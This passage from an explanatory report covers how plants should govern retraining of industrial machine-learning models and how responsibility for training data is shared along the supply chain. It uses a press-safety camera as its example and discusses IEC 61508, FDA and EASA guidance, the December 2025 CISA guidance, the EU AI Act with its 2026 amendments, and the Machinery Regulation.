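| Data checks and label audit | Repeat for the new records and the combined dataset |
| Test results | Repeat for every condition, including those with no new data |
| Alarm limits and confidence figures | Set them again |
| Drift detector's reference data | Update to match the new training data |
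| Failure-free hours | Start again from zero, unless engineers can justify carrying some over |
| Tests of independent interlocks | Still valid, but check how often the new model makes the interlocks act |

### How three industries approve changes

The 2010 edition of the functional safety standard IEC 61508 requires authorisation before a change begins and an analysis of its effect on safety. Engineers then go back to the earliest stage of the safety life cycle that the change affects and repeat the later stages. They document the change and verify and validate the result again.

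For ordinary software, this analysis can show that a change affects only one module and the few that depend on it. Retraining a neural network can shift every parameter, so engineers have to treat the whole model as changed, which makes frequent releases expensive.

A US law passed in December 2022 allows medical-device manufacturers to seek approval for a series of changes at once by submitting a predetermined change control plan with a new device. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the planned changes, give a method for developing, testing and introducing them, and assess their effects. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each.

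According to the December 2024 version of the guidance, the plan should contain only a few specific changes, and they must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer specifies the retraining triggers and acceptance criteria in advance. FDA expects the test data to come generally from different sites than the training data, and the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the original and the one before it. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the failure and does not release the change. The guidance also covers devices that update themselves, but FDA suggests clear boundaries on how far they may change.

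European aviation guidance is stricter about learning in service. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covers only models that developers train before approval and then freeze. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), a second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply the first proposal's general framework to specific fields of aviation.

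EASA also limits where learned software may be used. Aviation grades airborne software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. According to the concept paper, EASA will initially not accept supervised models at levels A and B. It will initially accept models trained without labels, as many anomaly detectors are, only at levels D and E.

### Which rules suit a plant

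The right rules for retraining depend on how the model can affect the plant. A model that is part of a safety function should stay frozen unless it is retrained under the full IEC 61508 procedure. Aviation's caution about using machine learning for the most critical functions also makes sense for plants, which can usually assign those functions to a simple switch or interlock.

A pre-approved plan suits models that advise people or optimise a process that has independent protection. A plant with 200 models cannot hold a full safety review every time it retrains one, but it can review one plan for each type of change. For the pump model, the plan might allow developers to refit the same kind of network with new data from the same sensors. A new sensor, a new type of pump or a higher alarm limit would need separate approval. The plan could expire after a year or after two failed releases in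 a row.

In the medical scheme, a regulator reviews the plan, but many plants have no outside body to do this for a maintenance model. A functional safety assessor who does not report to the developers could do it instead. Otherwise, the team that wants to release the model would also set the test it has to pass.

Continual learning is easiest to justify where the right answers arrive quickly, a wrong output does little harm and the model can change only within fixed limits. A soft sensor that shifts its estimates towards each day's laboratory result, by no more than a set amount, meets these conditions. The tank alarm does not meet them. It could learn to warn earlier when the level behaves unusually, but retraining should never be able to raise its limit above 2.30 m.

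## Who is responsible for the data

A plant that buys a model as part of a machine cannot follow all of the advice above by itself, because another company chose the training data and the plant sees only how the finished product behaves. Even if every company in the supply chain does its job properly, the product can still have a fault that none of them can find alone.

### One camera and four companies

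Suppose the plant bought the camera that stops the press when somebody comes near. A model developer trained the detector. An equipment maker built the detector into a camera unit and sells it under its own name. An integrator mounted the unit, wired it to the press controls and set the 1.5 m detection zone. The plant operates the unit.

| Company | Data it holds | What it can notice | What it can change |
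|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training images, labels and test results | Conditions in which the model does badly in tests | The model's parameters |
| Equipment maker | Its own product tests and customers' complaints | The same complaint from several plants | The model version in the product |
| Integrator | Camera height, angle and measured stopping time | Set-up mistakes, until it leaves the site | The mounting, the zone and the wiring |
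| Plant operator | Live images, light-curtain stops and near-miss reports | Missed people and needless stops at this press | Lighting, clothing, working routines and whether the camera is on |

The plant then replaces its light work coats with dark overalls. Over the next three months, the light curtain stops the press four times for people the camera had not detected. The plant can count these misses and may have pictures of them, but it cannot find out whether the training data included dark overalls. The developer could look that up in minutes but does not know about the misses.

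The equipment maker is in the best position to see a pattern. If 40 plants each have one such miss a year, each plant may attribute it to chance, while a maker that collected the reports would have 40 cases to study. The maker will hear about the misses only if a contract or law requires someone to report them.

Installation can create another gap. If an overhead crane gets in the way, the integrator might lower the camera from 4 m to 3 m. People then block the camera's view of each other more often, so the developer's tests at 4 m are no longer good evidence for this press. Staff at the plant may not know that the height matters, and the integrator's job ends at handover.

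If the equipment maker installs a new model version over the network at night, the plant's own test results are for a model it no longer uses.

CISA and its partners advise owners to agree on roles with the AI manufacturer, the OT supplier and any integrator or service provider, much as cloud customers do with their providers. They also want data owners, model developers and users within the plant to know their tasks, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an accident.

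A plant can work around some of its lack of access to the developer's data. The developer may have good reasons to withhold training images, which can show other customers' workers, but the plant mostly needs counts of what the images contain. A table showing 300 approaches by people in light coats and none by people in dark overalls would have answered its question. The plant can also keep a private set of test images from its own press and repeat the test after every update. Neither company would then have to share its images with the other.

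### The December 2025 guidance and its demands on vendors

CISA and its eight partner agencies organised their guidance, published on 3 December 2025, around four principles:

- *Understand AI.* Owners should learn the risks, train their staff and know how developers build a secure system.
- *Consider AI use in the OT domain.* They should check whether simpler technology would do, protect plant data and settle the vendor's role.
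- *Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks.* They should assign responsibilities, test the system outside production first and audit it regularly.
- *Embed oversight and failsafe practices.* They should monitor the system, keep people involved in critical decisions and prepare for its failure.

Under the second principle, the agencies list what owners should demand from vendors. The contract should describe every AI feature in the product. Vendors should supply a software bill of materials (an inventory of the product's components) and explain where its models come from and where they run. They should also warn customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Owners should also demand the data-use policy and the option of running without a constant connection, both described earlier. The contract should state when AI features can be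 switched on or off, and the operator should have that control.

At the press, the duty to warn could be the most valuable of these. If another plant had reported the dark overalls first, this plant would have heard about them before its own first miss. The right to disable the camera is useful only if the light curtain still protects people when the camera is off.

The list of demands on vendors does not include a description of the training data. A plant could obtain everything on the list and still not know, for example, whether the training images included anyone kneeling. Its contract should therefore also require the vendor to supply the table of counts and to announce each new model version before installing it.

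The guidance also includes an invented business case for predicting generator failures 30 days ahead. Its targets include 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early, which leaves out missed failures. It requires "reliable predictive failure detection" but sets no false-negative rate, so a plant that copied this example would have no agreed rate to hold its vendor to.

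The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing legal duties. BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks, Palo Alto Networks and Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to it. Most of the named companies sell network or security products, and none is a major maker of plant control systems. This may partly explain why the guidance is more useful on access and connections than on what a dataset should contain. A large oil company can probably negotiate these terms, but a workshop buying two cameras will usually get the standard contract.

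### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, gives some of these duties legal force. Most fall on the *provider*, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. Others fall on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. For high-risk systems, the main duties concerning data are:

- *Data governance (Article 10).* The provider must manage how it collects, labels and cleans data, and look for gaps. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose.
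- *Information for users (Article 13).* Where appropriate, the instructions must include relevant information about the training and test data.
- *Logging (Articles 12 and 19).* The system must record events automatically. The provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- *Operator duties (Article 26).* The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure that they suit the purpose. If it has reason to think that the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.
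- *Monitoring after sale (Articles 72 and 73).* The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days.

Together, these duties would close much of the gap in the camera example. The plant would have to report the four misses, and the equipment maker would have to look for similar cases elsewhere. The plant would still have no right to inspect the training images, although the authorities can demand access to them.

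*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, also tightened the rules between suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must specify in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will receive. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. An equipment maker that builds its product on a free, open-source detector may therefore have nobody to ask about the training data.

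A company can also turn an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for instance by using a people counter to stop a machine. The company then becomes the provider. The original provider must give the company its technical documentation, the known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it clearly stated beforehand that customers must not put the system to high-risk use.

### When an industrial component is high-risk

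An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways that matter to industry. The first is if it is a safety component of a product such as machinery, a lift or pressure equipment, or is itself such a product, and the law on that product requires an outside body to assess it. The second is if it is a safety component in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A chemical works does not fall into this second category merely because an accident there could be serious.

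The 2026 amendments also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI that serves only non-safety purposes, such as optimisation, convenience or quality control, does not qualify unless its failure "would endanger health and safety".

The press camera clearly performs a safety function. A model that schedules pump maintenance usually does not, if a missed fault only interrupts production. Learned controllers like the one at Yokkaichi are harder to classify. That model saves steam, which suggests that its purpose is optimisation, but a bad valve setting could be dangerous if the interlocks also failed. The definition leaves unclear whether to take the interlocks into account. Ignoring them would make many process controllers safety components, while relying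 on them would exclude most controllers from that category.

According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's draft guidelines cover AI that directly protects the physical integrity of infrastructure, but not systems that only inform or optimise, or those meant solely for cybersecurity. A model that shuts a valve to stop a water main from bursting would probably qualify, while one that forecasts demand would not. The Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) in May, before the new definition became law, so companies should not treat the examples as final.

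### Machinery after the 2026 amendments

The press camera is high-risk in principle, but most of the AI Act's duties will not apply to it directly. The 2026 amendments moved machinery from Section A of the Act's first annex, where the Act's requirements apply directly, to Section B, where the product's own law has to incorporate them. The European Commission must therefore add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by a delegated act, a law it adopts under powers given by Parliament and the Council.

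| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments entered into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products in Section A, and the latest date for the AI requirements for machinery to apply |

*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, explains that the purpose is to avoid duplicate assessment. In principle, a manufacturer will not need separate assessments of a safety component under the AI Act and of the complete machine. A plant may still have to deal with both sets of rules, because pressure equipment remains in Section A. A learned safety device on a pressure vessel could therefore come directly under the AI Act, while the camera at the press next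 to it does not.

Some rules for learned safety components will apply before the delegated act does. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) requires outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether a model frozen before sale has such behaviour. The camera would probably need outside assessment either way, because devices that detect people are on a second list. Manufacturers can assess their own products on that list only if they follow harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements, and EUROGIP notes that no harmonised standard for AI exists yet under the regulation.

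The regulation also requires some autonomous machines to record data about their safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. These records are meant to show an authority that the machine conforms to the law, so a plant that wants to use them to investigate why a machine failed to detect a person should secure access in its contract.

The delegated act must reflect the AI Act's requirements on data, documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy, as well as its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reports. These requirements do not include Article 26, on operators, or Article 25, on agreements between suppliers. The plant would still have its general duties as an employer, but no AI-specific duty to check input data or report a suspected risk to the equipment maker. The maker would have to monitor the camera after sale, but the plant would have no matching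 duty to tell it what happened, so the contract has to require those reports.

Changing the model can also change who is responsible. Under the Machinery Regulation, a company that makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it affects safety enough to require new protective measures. A plant that retrained the camera on its own pictures could meet both conditions, so it should agree on the change with the equipment maker first.

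For systems that remain directly under the AI Act, the transition rules give suppliers a reason not to update old models. If a supplier sold the first unit of a type before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements as long as the design does not change significantly. Lawyers may disagree about whether retraining on new data is a significant change, so a cautious supplier could decide to keep selling an outdated model rather than risk having to meet the new requirements.

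### Standards still in preparation

Companies usually follow harmonised standards to show that they meet European product law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026. By October 2026, they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

The draft standard on dataset quality, prEN 18284, is meant to define measures of representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness for training, validation and test data. It was still a draft project in August 2026, and the Parliament's October update lists all the remaining standards as under development. Once prEN 18284 is finished, a plant could ask a supplier to report against it and would not need to invent its own table.

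CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies responsible, adopted emergency measures in October 2025 to have the AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus. Machine makers may use the AI Act standards until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, so the delay affects them too.

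International work on functional safety is at a similar stage. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report discussed in the first section, has been available since January 2024. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional protection around an AI system, and the use of AI to design safety functions. It is meant to make developers aware of the risks and methods, so a supplier cannot prove compliance by citing it.

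Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is to contain requirements in part 1 and worked examples in part 3. The British standards body BSI describes it as joint work by specialists in AI and in functional safety. Part 1 was still a project in May 2026. The latest recorded step for part 3 was the end of the comment period on its committee draft, on 11 April 2026. A buyer can use the drafts to prepare questions for a supplier, but should be wary of a claim to meet the finished specification.

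### The same press in the United States

The December 2025 guidance adds no legal duties in the United States. An older Occupational Safety and Health Administration rule on mechanical power presses, 29 CFR 1910.217, already covers the press and makes the employer responsible for providing guards or protective devices and ensuring their use. European product law puts the main burden on the manufacturer.

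The American approach makes the employer responsible, as the organisation that can see the press and switch it off, but the employer usually has the least information about the training data. Under the rule, if a device that senses people fails internally, the press must still be able to stop normally, and the device must indicate the failure and block the next stroke until someone corrects it. This works for a light curtain with a broken receiver, but a camera may miss a kneeling man even though no part is broken, and it would then have no failure to indicate.

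### The complaint about vague and costly rules

Machine makers had complained about the burden of the AI Act, and European legislators accepted part of the criticism. In the preamble to the 2026 amendments, they attribute a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They also acknowledge that the old definition of a safety component was unclear. They give no cost for a typical machine maker, so the size of the burden is difficult to judge.

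The complaint about vagueness is fair when it comes to data. The AI Act requires "sufficiently representative" datasets but does not specify how many examples are sufficient. At the press, one engineer might argue for ten pictures of each of the 240 combinations of conditions, and another for 300. A law that also covers toys and lifts could hardly set that number, so it leaves the detail to standards, and the standard on datasets does not exist yet.

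The European Trade Union Confederation opposed the change for machinery. Writing for the confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that robust requirements for AI that protects workers are necessary. They describe a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They also argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork. The preamble supports this argument by listing three provisions that let companies add AI risks to their existing risk and quality systems.

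Their objection to the waiting time is weaker. They warn that protections could remain in limbo until August 2028, but the wait is the same for products still directly under the AI Act. Their concern about the delegated act's contents is more serious, especially since the act need not include the operator's duties.

The cost also depends on which records a company already keeps. An equipment maker that can trace a labelling mistake to the affected cameras has many of the records that Article 10 calls for, so it pays much less than one that never kept them.

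Both sides have reason to want the details soon. A company designing a camera for sale in late 2028 does not yet know exactly how it will have to prove that its data are good enough. Ståhl and Romani want the Commission to publish a timetable with milestones and act well before the deadline. Meanwhile, the company can start keeping the records described in Article 10, because the delegated act has to reflect that article.
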